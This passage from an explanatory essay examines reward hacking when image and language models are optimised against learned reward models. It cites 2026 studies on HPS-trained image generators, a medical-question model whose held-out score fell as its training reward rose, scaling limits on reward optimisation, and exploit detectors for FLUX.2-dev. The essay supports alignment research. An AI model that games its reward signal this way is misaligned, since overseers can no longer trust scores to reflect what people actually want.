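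Both this and the recognisable pictures from robust classifiers described earlier weaken the claim that searching a classifier always gives noise. But these searches stayed near a photograph or started from a suitable seed, and Salvatore and colleagues' searches from pure noise did much worse. A recognisable result also isn't necessarily the highest-scoring one, since even an exact classifier's log-odds may have no maximum.

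A commenter on Davis's post doubted that the method would carry over to values. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes to an input should not affect its label. For photographs, a small distance in pixels works fairly well, but nobody has an equivalent for plans or states of the world. Asking people to label every unusual case would be slow, and people's judgement may have adversarial examples too. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is evidence of that, since fairly small changes to a picture misled its human subjects.

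### Training against a learned reward

Developers now routinely optimise image and language models against reward models, networks that learn to predict people's preferences. This is much closer to Soares's case than ordinary face generation is. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator, for about 3,000 steps against different rewards, including HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences.

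With HPS as the reward, the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Their colours were unrealistic and oversaturated, and soon after step 1,200 the measurements began to collapse. Training with any of the rewards produced structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues compared 202 pairs of pictures, each pair having one picture with such faults and one without. HPS scored the faultless picture higher in only 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than guessing. Training on HPS therefore did little to discourage faults that came with something HPS rewarded.

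Even so, training made the generator better overall on WISE, a benchmark for generating images.

| Training | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro-1B) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and a detector for structural faults | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |

The analogy with the most face-like image is therefore only partial. In both cases, an optimiser exploits errors in a fixed, learned score. But Hong and colleagues changed the generator's weights instead of searching freely over pixels, so much of what the generator had learned about pictures still constrained its output. It produced pictures with flaws that people could identify, rather than noise. The experiment supports Erdil's warning about learned scores, but it doesn't show that a strong optimiser would ruin everything people value.

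Other experiments have found similar effects. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes generators that added people nobody had asked for, because the reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate test after about 240 steps, then declined on that test while its training score rose to 72%. On science questions, the separate test score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

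### How much optimisation a score can bear

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make the outputs worse. If the score equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every output correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the best of more and more samples then does no systematic harm. The harm depends on whether the score's errors favour outputs that the optimiser can find.

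Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the benefit. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that developers know them only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. The average gain over the original model is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

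where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the original one, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit. More data helps only slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data's limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then picked the answer that the small model scored highest among up to 8,192 candidates and looked up the large model's score for it. The highest gain closely followed the predicted square root of log M, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

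In their theory, an ideal score gives each answer its expected true reward, so an answer the data contain no information about gets only the average. Optimising such a score can stop improving the true reward, but can't lower it on average. The declines seen in practice suggest that real reward models give some unfamiliar outputs high scores without good evidence.

Even a lot of human feedback doesn't prevent this. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes. When they optimised the image generator FLUX.2-dev against it alone, the reward kept rising while picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. They added checks that each picture contained what the prompt asked for, and detectors for known exploits such as unrequested, garbled text. Detecting an exploit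 cancels any positive preference reward for that picture. The detectors never add reward, so they don't become a new target.

With these additions, the trained generator gained 69 Elo points over the original in blind votes, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ban and colleagues could write the detectors because they had seen the exploits in the pictures. Writing detectors for plans whose faults people can't recognise would be much harder.
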